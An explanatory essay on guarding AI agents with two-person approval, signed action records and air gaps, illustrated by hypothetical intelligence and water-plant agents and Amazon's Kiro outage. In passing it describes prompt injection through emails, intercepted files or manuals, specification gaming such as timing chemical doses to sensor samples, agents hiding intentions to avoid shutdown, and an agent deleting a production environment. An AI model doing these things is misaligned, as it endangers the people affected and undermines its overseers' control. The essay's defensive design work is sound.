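# Two-Person Approval and Air-Gapped Execution for High-Sensitivity AI Agents

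## What two-person approval and air gaps are, and what they guard against

Two-person approval and air gaps are security measures for places where one mistake, or one disloyal employee, could do grave harm. Two-person approval means that a sensitive action runs only after two authorized people other than the requester approve it. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside, either directly or through another machine. Both measures are older than modern AI, but they matter for AI now because agents have started to work in defence and critical infrastructure, where both were already customary.

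An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or changing records. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe the usual design as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning routine. Someone gives it a goal, such as keeping a server's downtime low, and the model works out the steps, sometimes starting other agents to handle parts of the job. Such a system is meant to run without continuous human attention. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so giving an agent classified files or control of a plant goes against their advice.

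The two-person rule has several names with slightly different meanings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *two-person control* as the continuous watch of material by at least two authorized people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces, describes *dual authorization*, which requires two authorized people to approve a command before it executes. Dual authorization suits software better because nobody can physically watch an agent work. It leaves open whether the person who wants the action (the requester) may count as one of the two. Two-person approval in the strict sense excludes the requester, so three people take part. The glossary's requirement that each person be able to detect errors is also worth keeping, because two approvers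 who cannot tell a wrong chemical dose from a right one provide no check.

Synac's *air gap* gives a technical definition in which the systems have no physical connection and data moves between them only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. This definition allows data to cross, and much of the trouble with air gaps comes from the disks that carry it. The definition is also dated. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to an industry mailing list on network security, quotes a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly". For an agent, the strict reading also requires the model itself to run inside the gap, because an agent that sends its prompts to a vendor's data center is not isolated.

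### Where the two-person rule comes from

Most people know the two-person rule from films in which two missile officers turn their keys together. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, describes its use a century before the missiles. In 1855 three London firms sent gold worth £12,000 to Paris in safes that each had two locks with different keys. The railway company kept the keys off the train so that nobody on board could open the safes. The locks worked as intended, but the keys were not guarded well enough to stop a career criminal named Edward Ager from stealing the gold. An accomplice inside the company gave him a wax impression of one key, and he took an impression of the other himself from an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone.

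Half a century later, a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants in safe deposit vaults were "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight". The committee blamed courtesy on one side and laziness on the other. The two-person system had become a one-person system for everyone's convenience, with no criminal involved.

The practice became doctrine in the handling of nuclear weapons. By Pedersen's account, weapons with dual combination locks appeared as early as 1958. In June 1962 President Kennedy issued a memorandum on such locks, and his science adviser Jerome Wiesner attached a list of what they should guard against. The list began with "an individual psychotic" and also included unauthorized use by American or allied troops and seizure by an organized group. When technicians changed a lock's code, two men each entered half of it. In the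 missile silos, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

The US Air Force says the aim is to prevent a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", which covers mistakes as well as sabotage. Its rules also require each member of the pair to be able to spot a wrong act quickly. Pedersen calls this a real change from a 1979 Navy-sponsored report, because merely being present was no longer enough. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) still relies on two-person teams, and it bars anyone with access to a category of secrets about how to set off a weapon without authority from serving on them. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) permits a breach of the rule when there is an immediate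 threat to people or to the weapon.

### Isolated networks and their administrators

Organizations extended the two-person rule to secrets stored on computers one case at a time, usually after a loss. Schneier recalls in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that the US Navy put its cipher keys under two-man control after Chief Warrant Officer John Walker sold keys to the Soviet Union.

In 2010 thousands of military documents and diplomatic cables leaked from SIPRNet, the network that the US Defense Department keeps apart from the internet for classified traffic. Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst whom a court-martial later convicted, was suspected of downloading the files and writing them to a compact disk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). Separation from the internet did not stop someone at a terminal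 with a disk drive from copying files. That November US Cyber Command ordered units to disable writing to removable media immediately. According to an official notice about the order, *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet*, unauthorized transfers of this kind happened routinely on classified networks. By March 2011 the department had disabled copying on nearly 90 percent of its classified computers, Cronk (2011) reported in *DOD Takes Steps to Secure Classified Data*. The rest kept the ability for operational reasons. According to eWeek, the Pentagon now wanted two people involved in transfers from classified to unclassified machines, so the two-person rule had been extended to transfers off the isolated network before Edward Snowden became publicly known.

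Snowden was a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii whose job included moving files between the agency's servers. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that roughly 1,000 other administrators had similar access (The Washington Times, 2013). In July 2013 Alexander announced a two-man rule for administrators. Fewer of them would be able to write to removable media, those who could would have to do it in pairs, and opening a server room would take two people, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *US overhauling intelligence access to try to prevent another mega-leak*. The rule would be hard to apply everywhere, because there were some 15,000 sites to fix and a number of them were so small that they had only one administrator,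 according to Alexander, quoted in Dozier's *NSA enacts anti-leak measures*.

Three years later, the inspector general's auditors found that the NSA had only partly put two-person controls in place at its data centers. They visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three. The sites were not a statistical sample, so they can't represent the whole worldwide agency, and redactions hide much of the detail. Still, the NSA had strong reason to get the controls right. Its officials told the auditors that they had been more concerned with taking action than with working out which risks to reduce. The number of people with privileged access increased, even though the agency had set out to reduce it.

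Pedersen describes a stricter design, proposed by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in which two administrators separately make the same change on cloned machines, and the change takes effect only if the results match. In a trial, the researchers asked users to plant a back door. The system caught every one because no two users chose the same back door, but it would have missed one that two administrators had agreed on beforehand.

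### Two examples

This comparison uses two hypothetical agents. Agent A answers analysts' questions at an intelligence agency by searching a large store of classified files and writing summaries. It operates no machinery and changes no records, and the main danger is disclosure of a secret to someone inside or outside the agency who should not have it. Agent B reads the sensors at a water treatment plant and proposes settings for the pumps that dose the water with chlorine and other chemicals. Little of the information it handles is secret. The main danger is a harmful action, since too little disinfectant leaves germs in the water and too much of a treatment chemical can injure the people who drink it.

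Two-person approval checks only the actions that somebody has decided in advance should require two people to approve. Isolation limits where data can go and what the agent can reach, but it doesn't check whether the agent's actions within those limits are sensible.

### Four dangers

The most ordinary danger is unintentional error. Language models make mistakes in fluent prose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners trace this to training, in which models learn to produce text resembling what people rate highly but do not learn to recognize the limits of their knowledge. Suppose agent B confuses two units and proposes ten times the proper dose. Two approvers who know the plant have a good chance of stopping it. An air gap would not help, because the pumps are on the same side of the gap as the agent. Agent A's errors are harder to catch by approval. If it drops a caveat from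 a summary, approvers would notice only by going back to the files, which is the work the agency bought the agent to avoid. If it puts a protected source's name into a summary for the wrong colleague, the air gap at least keeps the leak inside the building.

A malicious insider, meaning a person who misuses legitimate access, can use an agent to carry out an attack. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad rights over the file system. A user with no special privileges asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program does for a user what the user could not do alone. Two-person approval addresses this case if deleting logs is on the list of actions that need it. The requester must then deceive or recruit two other people, which makes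 an attack harder but not impossible. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow, as Pedersen recounts, the vault combination was split between two guards. An employee told the robbers which two, and the robbers poured accelerant over them until they gave in.

Isolation protects less against insiders, as the SIPRNet leak showed. It does force them to carry the data out themselves, which searches, disabled drives and two-person transfer rules can make harder. With agent A, however, an insider may not need a disk, because they could ask reasonable-looking questions for a few weeks and memorize the answers or write them in a notebook. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, partly blamed the Snowden breach on the practice of putting everything on one server. An agent that searches every file for every analyst repeats that practice and makes the data easier to find. The remedy is to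 let the agent open only the files the requester is allowed to see, which neither two-person approval nor an air gap does.

In prompt injection, an outside attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agencies' example is a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Web pages and output from other software tools can also carry such instructions. A hijacked agent keeps its legitimate access and may appear to be working normally. Isolation closes the routes by which outsiders can send text to the agent and the route by which stolen data would leave.

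But text still comes in on the disk. Agent A's files contain intercepted messages and captured documents, many written by adversaries, and an adversary who expects interception can write text to manipulate the agent. Because the air gap makes it hard to get data out, such an attack is more likely to slant the agent's summaries than to steal data. Two people who approve the release of summaries will catch a crude slant but probably miss a subtle one. Agent B is more exposed, because an attack on it can succeed without sending any data out. A false line in a supplier's dosing manual would be enough, and the approvers would then be the main defence. They will stop a number far outside the normal range more reliably than one at its edge.

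The last danger is specification gaming, in which an agent pursues its task by means nobody wanted. It can happen without an attacker or an ordinary mistake. The agencies imagine an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require a reboot. Agent B, told to keep chlorine readings within limits at the lowest cost, might concentrate its dosing just before the sensor takes each sample. Isolation rules out shortcuts that use an outside network, but this one lies wholly inside the plant. Approvers can catch it if they see the pattern, but if they review one dose at a time, each may look fine.

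The agencies also report that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. An approver who reads only agent B's explanation of a proposed dose cannot verify it. The approver must also receive the exact setting and the sensor readings behind it through a channel the agent cannot alter.

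## How an agent's action passes through two approvers

Suppose the operator on shift has told agent B to keep the chlorine in the outgoing water within limits. The agent detects that the level is falling and proposes raising the dose from 1.8 to 2.4 milligrams per litre. The proposal goes to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that holds the only credentials the pump controls accept. The agent can send requests to the gateway but can't change its settings. The operator counts as the requester, even though nobody asked for this particular dose, because the agent works on the operator's instructions.

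From there the procedure runs as follows:

1. The gateway compares the proposed action with a policy that people wrote in advance. It rejects forbidden actions, runs exempt ones and holds the rest for two-person approval.
2. For a held action, the gateway stores an unchangeable record of exactly what would run, with a serial number and a deadline. It then computes a hash of the record, a short string that serves as a fingerprint.
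3. The gateway sends the record and the relevant sensor readings to two approvers. The requester can't be one of them, and neither approver sees the other's answer.
4. Each approver signs the hash or refuses. A single refusal closes the request, and so does a missed deadline. The pumps then fall back to a setting that people chose beforehand.
5. Once it has valid signatures from two different people on the same hash, the gateway checks that the requester still has the right to ask and that the readings are still close to those the approvers saw.
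6. The gateway issues a credential that works once, for this hash only, and expires within minutes.
7. The gateway runs the stored record, not a new message from the agent, and cancels the credential.
8. The gateway logs every step, including refusals and missed deadlines.

The only exception is the emergency override, which lets one authorized person release a held action alone if waiting is dangerous. The gateway logs the person's name and reason, immediately alerts both approvers, and opens a review.

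### Policy, record and signature

Mistakes in the policy are the most serious because an action that the gateway lets through skips all the later steps. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends that fixed rules make the final decision about which actions to hold. A language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent is a poor judge, since prompt injection could get it to mark a request as low-risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for the rules: block dangerous actions, allow harmless ones, and send the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Under such rules, Agent B could read sensors freely, would need approval to change a dose, and could never switch off the chlorine alarm.

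Most of an agent's actions may fall into the harmless group. Somarouthu (2026) reported in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9 percent of the tool calls made by one Amazon team's agent only read data. That agent diagnosed faults, so the share would be lower for an agent that mainly makes changes.

In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) tested a program that checks each tool call against a written policy, and measured a median of 53 milliseconds per check. Uchibeke also offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into unauthorized actions. They succeeded 74.6 percent of the time under a permissive policy and never in 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The program's protection therefore depended on the rules it enforced, and somebody who knows the plant has to write those rules.

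The record and its hash come from a design by Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*. Their gateway first rewrites the action in a standard form, so that a different order of fields does not produce a different fingerprint. It then computes

h = SHA-256(standard form of the action),

where SHA-256 is a widely used hash function with a 256-bit output. A change from 2.4 to 2.5 in the record gives a completely different h, and the function's designers meant it to be infeasible to find two records with the same one. For agent B the record would name the pump, the chemical, the new dose, the start time and the duration. The agent's explanation is not part of the record. Approvers may read it, but in a box that marks it as untrusted.

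An approver signs with a passkey, a private key that stays on the approver's phone. Anyone with the matching public key can later verify that this phone signed this hash. The phone doesn't display what the hash stands for, so approvers still depend on the gateway to show them the true record. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, the separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own machine. The phone would matter if an attacker took over that machine, and that possibility is reason enough for a water plant to use one.

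Their design has a single approver. Extending it to two is simple in principle, since the gateway only has to check for two valid signatures from different people, but agent software has been slow to offer this. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording who authorized an agent to do what, supports sequential approval by several people, with simultaneous approval planned as an extension. Sequential approval makes it harder for the second person to judge independently, because they may know that the first has already agreed.

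Agent B never handles the credential that the two signatures release. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a broker that works this way and leaves no secrets on the agent's machine. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the agent's software can bypass the check, and that several permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. A water plant can address the bypass by configuring its pump controls to ignore every machine except the gateway. Approvers are more likely to catch a harmful combination of actions if they see the whole plan.

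### Refusals, deadlines and emergencies

Most existing systems treat a lack of response as a rejection. In *Right to History* (2026), a design for software that supervises agents, a missed deadline counts as a rejection. When somebody approves, the software repeats all its checks on the original action, because the agent's permissions may have changed while the action was waiting.

Blocking an action can cause harm. If nobody answers agent B's request, the pumps continue at 1.8 milligrams per litre while the chlorine level keeps falling. Policy writers therefore have to choose a fallback for each kind of action, such as handing the pumps to a simple automatic controller and calling the duty engineer. AWS also recommends escalating requests to other reviewers when the usual ones don't answer.

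Reviewers may also be missing for ordinary reasons, such as having changed jobs. In March 2026 AWS added test requests to its approval product so that administrators can check whether approvers are still reachable before an approval is needed, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026).

The emergency override deserves as much care as the ordinary route, because an attacker or an impatient colleague will look for it. A plant can reserve it for immediate threats, as the US Air Force does. The agent must not be able to invoke the override or hold its credential. The override should cover only a short list of actions, ideally those that move the plant toward a known safe state. The gateway should still freeze and fingerprint the action, so that the later review examines what ran. If operators use the override every week, the list of gated actions or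 the approvers' rota is wrong.

### Why a change voids the approval

The two approvers approved a dose of 2.4 based on the afternoon's readings. If the agent, a software fault or an attacker changes the dose before the pump receives it, the approval must become void, whether the new value is 24 or 2.41. A gateway that allowed "insignificant" changes would have to decide which changes were significant, and that decision belongs to the approvers. If the plant wants some leeway, it can write a range into the record, such as "between 2.3 and 2.5", which the approvers can accept or refuse.

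The European payment rules that Kodathala and colleagues take as their template already tie the code a customer enters for a remote payment to one amount and one payee. Changing either makes the code invalid. Similarly, on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a new change to a proposal cancels an earlier approval by GitHub's AI reviewer just as it would a person's, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

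Software can accidentally break the link between approval and action. If the gateway shows the approvers the contents of a file and then reopens the file to act, anyone who edits it in between changes the action without touching the approval. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) contrasts this second reading with running a stored copy that nobody can alter, which prevents the problem. For agents that operate a web browser, *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) adds a last-moment check in which the browser compares the outgoing action with the approved one, because the web page may have changed since the user agreed.

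Kodathala and colleagues audited ten current runtimes, the programs in which agents run, and were able to test eight for whether an action could be changed after approval. In four of the eight, it could. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. In scripted trials, the group's own gateway stopped every substituted or repeated action, while approvals not tied to a particular action let them all through. Those trials test the software link between approval and action, but a person can still approve a bad dose that the gateway displays correctly.

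An unchanged action can also become wrong when conditions change. A dose that suits the flow at two o'clock may be too high at four, when the town uses less water. *Approved Too Late* (2026) describes a way to measure this by keeping the proposed action fixed and running the same rule-based checker at a later point in the recorded history. A plant could run that test on its own records to choose an expiry time. The gateway checks the readings again in step 5 because conditions can change in this way.

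### Actions, plans and batches

Approving every dose separately gives the tightest control and is the easiest version to explain to an inspector. It also produces the most requests, which makes people more likely to approve without reading, and it hides patterns, such as doses timed to the sensor's samples.

Approvers have a better chance of noticing a problem when they see a whole plan, such as the next twelve hourly doses with their times. The gateway hashes the entire list in order, so the agent can't add, drop or rearrange doses. But agents usually revise their plans as new readings come in, and every revision voids the approval for all the remaining steps. Approving whole plans therefore suits work that is predictable for several hours, and works poorly during a storm, when river water changes by the minute.

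A batch is a set of separate actions that approvers review in one sitting, such as small adjustments to 40 pumps. Reviewing them together saves time, but approvers can miss one bad entry among 39 good ones. Giving each entry its own hash lets an approver refuse the bad one without sending back the rest.

Approvers can also grant permission in advance for a kind of action. AWS accepts such standing grants for routine work if each covers a specific command or resource and the organization can revoke it, but advises against grants with no limits on the details. Kodathala and colleagues would fix every detail unless the approvers expressly leave it open, and would cap the number of uses. Even with a cap, small changes can add up. If a grant allows twelve changes of at most 0.1 milligrams per litre each, an agent starting from a dose of 1.8 could reach 1.8 + 12 × 0.1 = 3.0. A grant that instead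 keeps the dose between 1.7 and 1.9 prevents this, however many changes the agent makes.

For agent B, a narrow grant for routine adjustments and individual approval for anything outside it would probably work best. Two people should approve the grant itself, because it replaces all the approvals that would have followed.

### Counting approvals or splitting a key

The gateway in this example counts signatures and then uses its own credential. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for clients do much the same, often inside a tamper-resistant device. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) points out that the counting program and the master key form a single point of failure, so an attacker who controls it needs no approvals.

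The alternative is to split the key so that no single machine or person has it. Suppose the key is 7 and arithmetic wraps around at 11, as hours do at 12. The line y = 7 + 3x, whose slope of 3 is random and secret, passes through the points (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). Three people each get one of these points as a share. Any two shares determine the line, and therefore its value at x = 0, which is the key. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is exactly one line through that point. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers. With three shares instead of two, losing one doesn't lock everyone out.

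Splitting a key between two people removes the single point of failure only while the key stays split. If they combine their shares on one computer, that computer holds the whole key and can use it for any action until somebody erases it. More elaborate schemes avoid this by having the two people's devices jointly sign one hash without assembling the key. The key holders still need software that shows them what they are signing, and the pump controls still need a signature checker in front of them. An attacker who steals two approvers' keys or shares defeats both arrangements.

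The counting gateway suits daily doses because it can apply a policy, enforce deadlines and record who approved what. The split key is better for rare, powerful actions, especially changes to the gateway's own rules. Without protection like this, one administrator could turn off two-person approval and act alone.

### What existing products do

AWS's multi-party approval service comes close to the full procedure. An administrator sets up a team of at least three approvers and requires approval from at least two of them. AWS's *Create an approval team* recommends requiring fewer approvals than there are team members. A protected operation then waits up to 24 hours for approval. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, approvers who don't answer count as rejecting the operation, and changes to the team itself need the team's approval. Since February 2026, each approver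 has also had to enter a six-digit code from an email before their vote counts (AWS, 2026).

The operation runs as soon as enough people agree, so with a threshold of three in a team of five, it would go ahead even if two approvers objected. That is reasonable for a team of equals, but less so for agent B, where the one chemist who refuses may be the only person who has seen the problem.

AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026), written for its European cloud, lists only four operations that the service covers, all concerning access to backups in what AWS calls a logically air-gapped vault. The vault relies on encryption that AWS controls, as an AWS blog post explains, rather than on the absence of a network connection. AWS advises against using the service for operations that can't wait.

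Microsoft's equivalent for Intune, its program for managing an organization's computers and phones, covers more kinds of actions, including remote wipes and scripts sent to devices. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, administrators can't approve their own requests, whatever their rank. But only one other person has to approve, so the requester is one of the two people involved. After approval, the requester has to return and press a button to carry out the request. A request that nobody processes within three days expires. Intune sends no notifications, so anyone in a hurry has to contact an approver directly.

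An approval system can also lock itself, as can happen in Intune. If an organization requires approval for changes to administrators' roles before giving its approvers the right roles, assigning those roles needs an approval that no one can yet give. Microsoft's fix is to delete that requirement, assign the roles and start again. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists Intune's approval feature as a countermeasure against intruders, but its *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* warns of delays and of giving the approver role to the wrong accounts.

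GitHub in effect treats the person who assigns a task to its coding agent, Copilot, as the requester of the resulting change. Copilot asks that person to review the change, but if the project requires approvals, their approval does not count and somebody else has to approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This is the right rule for agents generally, because otherwise one person could have an agent write something and then approve it as though it were a colleague's work.

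Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count its AI reviewer's approval toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If a project requires two approvals and turns the setting on, a change may go through with only one human approver, which is no longer two-person approval. That may be fine for changes to a website's text.

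### The Kiro case

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS tool that shows customers their spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage had lasted 13 hours and that an AI agent had caused it. Engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses, make certain changes. According to Techzine's summary of the report, *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

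Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though such changes normally required it. A senior AWS employee described at least two such outages in recent months as "small but entirely foreseeable". The other outage reportedly involved an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer. At the time, Amazon's leaders wanted 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding every week and were tracking who did. This may have made engineers more willing to leave a repair to the agent.

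Amazon disputed nearly all of this the next day. It blamed "user error" and a role configured with the wrong permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. The company told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorization before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

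Amazon also called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* and reports from other outlets said that Amazon had earlier called AI's involvement a coincidence. According to Techzine, Amazon had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". That statement and the denial can both be true if something went wrong inside Amazon without disrupting AWS's customers, but outsiders cannot check this.

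The two accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. Amazon's reply does not dispute that an agent made the change with an engineer's permissions, or that those permissions were too broad. Afterwards, the company introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (production means the systems that customers use), which suggests that review by a second person had not been required before. The Stack noted that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

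Kiro's default authorization request would not have provided the missing check either, because it goes to the person using the tool, who counts as the requester under this procedure.

### What Amazon changed in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site then had an outage on 2 March that caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and another on 5 March that caused 6.3 million lost orders, according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarized. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes.

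Many outlets repeated that rule, but Amazon denies that it exists. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the company told Fortune no such sign-off was required. In a published correction, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It wrote that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved code written by AI. In that one case, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. According to the documents that NDTV describes, the assistant Q played a larger part and helped trigger the outage on 2 March.

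The evidence is better for a change that was not specific to AI. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 of Amazon's most important retail systems had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks. NDTV takes these details from Business Insider. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC separately obtained documents in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, promised "controlled friction" for critical systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial of the senior sign-off rule. The two are compatible because a rule for every change to a critical system is not a rule about AI.

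Two-person review was apparently not new at Amazon. The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* reports that some teams had skipped or relaxed it, and that the change behind the 5 March outage had bypassed the formal approval process. Skipping approval is much harder when a gateway holds the only working credential than when engineers have to remember a rule.

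Amazon has since changed what it asks of engineers more broadly. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that by November 2026, the company's guidelines for engineering roles stressed results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

### Agents with borrowed permissions

Companies often give experienced people more access than they need, and this usually causes no harm. An engineer who is allowed to delete a production environment will hardly ever do so to fix a spending report. An agent running under the same role may treat deletion as a way to complete the task, and it can act before anyone has time to object. The agent also inherits the role's exemptions, so if the engineer can make changes without a second approval, the agent can too.

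The agent should have its own account, with fewer permissions than the person it works for. With AWS's service, the requester must already have permission to carry out the operation, and AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* explains that the approved operation runs only if the requester still has that permission when the request is approved. This is safe for operations on AWS's list of those requiring approval, but an agent with the person's permissions could immediately carry out any dangerous operation missing from the list.

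Microsoft's Azure cloud protects backups with a separate object, called a Resource Guard, that controls critical operations. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* requires that someone other than the backup administrator own the Resource Guard. The administrator can request permission for a critical operation and receive it only when it is needed, as *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* describes. If the same arrangement covered everything an agent can do, an action that nobody thought to list would not run, because the agent would have no permission for it.

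Agent B's account would let it only read sensors and submit proposals, even though the operator who gave it the task can work the pumps by hand. If Kiro had been given a similar account in December 2025, it could have proposed deleting the environment but could not have used the engineer's misconfigured role to delete it.

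## How much protection a second approver adds

The gateway ensures that two people sign the same dose, but the second person may still miss whatever the first one missed. How much the second signature helps depends on how often one approver overlooks a bad request and how likely the other is to overlook the same one.

### The arithmetic

Let N be the probability that each approver signs a bad request. If the two approvers' mistakes are unrelated, both sign with probability N². Two people who each miss one bad request in ten (N = 0.10) would together miss one in a hundred.

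Two approvers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Two chemists at the same plant read the same sensors, find the same requests difficult, and probably had the same training. They can make the same mistake even if neither sees the other's answer, as the procedure requires. The protection a second approver adds therefore depends on C, the probability that the second approver misses a bad request that the first has missed. If the first approver misses a bad request with probability N, both miss it with probability N × C.

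Nuclear engineers have long needed values for C because they estimate how often one operator error follows another. Many still use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann presented to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). An analyst judges how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time, chooses one of five levels of dependence, and applies the formula for that level. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas below for the second task.

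| Dependence | C | Both miss if N = 0.10 | Both miss if N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1.45% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 1% |

With high dependence and N = 0.10, for example, C is (1 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55, and 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055.

All five formulas have the form C = a + (1 − a)N, where a, the degree of dependence, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One interpretation is that the second approver repeats the first one's mistake in a fraction a of cases and judges independently in the rest. So however careful both people are, a second approver can't cut misses by more than a factor of 1/a, which is 2 at high dependence. Training that lowers N from 0.10 to 0.01 cuts joint misses by a factor of 100 if the two people's mistakes are independent, but only by a factor of about 11 at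 high dependence.

Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of a and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tried to measure a with student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent power, and got values between 20 and 100 percent for eight pairs of tasks. These values probably overstate the dependence between two approvers, because the same student did both tasks and all eight pairs had at least one trial in which both tasks failed. With only 12 to 16 trials per pair, one student more or less would also change the result substantially. The THERP levels are therefore better for exploring hypothetical cases than for predicting how a particular pair of approvers will perform.

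Adding a second approver also blocks more good requests. If each approver independently refuses 5 percent of good requests, and one refusal stops an action, then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent of good requests are blocked. If the approvers tend to refuse the same requests, the share is smaller, about 7.4 percent at the high level of dependence. So a plant that picks two very different approvers catches more bad doses than one that picks similar approvers, but it also stops more good doses and leaves the pumps on their fallback setting more often.

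Requiring two approvals from a team of three changes the balance between bad approvals and wrongful refusals. Suppose all three answer every request and their mistakes are unrelated. A bad request gets through if at least two miss it, which happens 2.8 percent of the time. A good request fails if at least two refuse it, which happens 0.7 percent of the time. This rule suits operations where a wrongful refusal does serious harm and a bad approval can be reversed. It doesn't suit adding chemicals to drinking water, where a wrongful refusal doesn't do serious harm and a bad approval can't be reversed.

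### Radiologists and nurses in pairs

Breast screening comes close to the ideal arrangement. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two radiologists read each of 99,013 mammograms, the second without knowing the first's decision. A woman came back for tests if either radiologist asked for them, just as a single refusal stops an action. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers brought the total to 698. False alarms rose from 2,312 to 2,842, or six to seven more for each additional cancer found.

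These numbers leave out the cancers that both radiologists missed, which are needed to calculate C. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that double reading found 87.7 percent of cancers in a British trial. If the same share applies here, the women had about 796 cancers in all. The first readers missed 180 of them (N = 0.23), and the second readers missed 98 of those 180 (C = 0.54). If their mistakes had been unrelated, the second readers would have missed only about 41 of the 180. These values of N and C put a at roughly 0.4, not far below THERP's high level. The estimate combines two screening programmes and assumes that both readers were equally good, so it could be well off.

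The false alarms overlapped even more. If the second readers raised about as many as the first, about three-quarters of theirs were for women the first readers had already recalled. Some healthy tissue looks suspicious to almost any radiologist, and some tumours look harmless. Presumably, some safe agent requests likewise look suspicious to almost any approver, and some harmful ones look safe.

Double-checking by nurses has a poorer record. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. The second nurse eliminated 29 percent of the errors, which corresponds to C = 0.71, worse than THERP's high level for any reasonably careful nurse. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small reduction mattered clinically.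 *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 review that found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the check.

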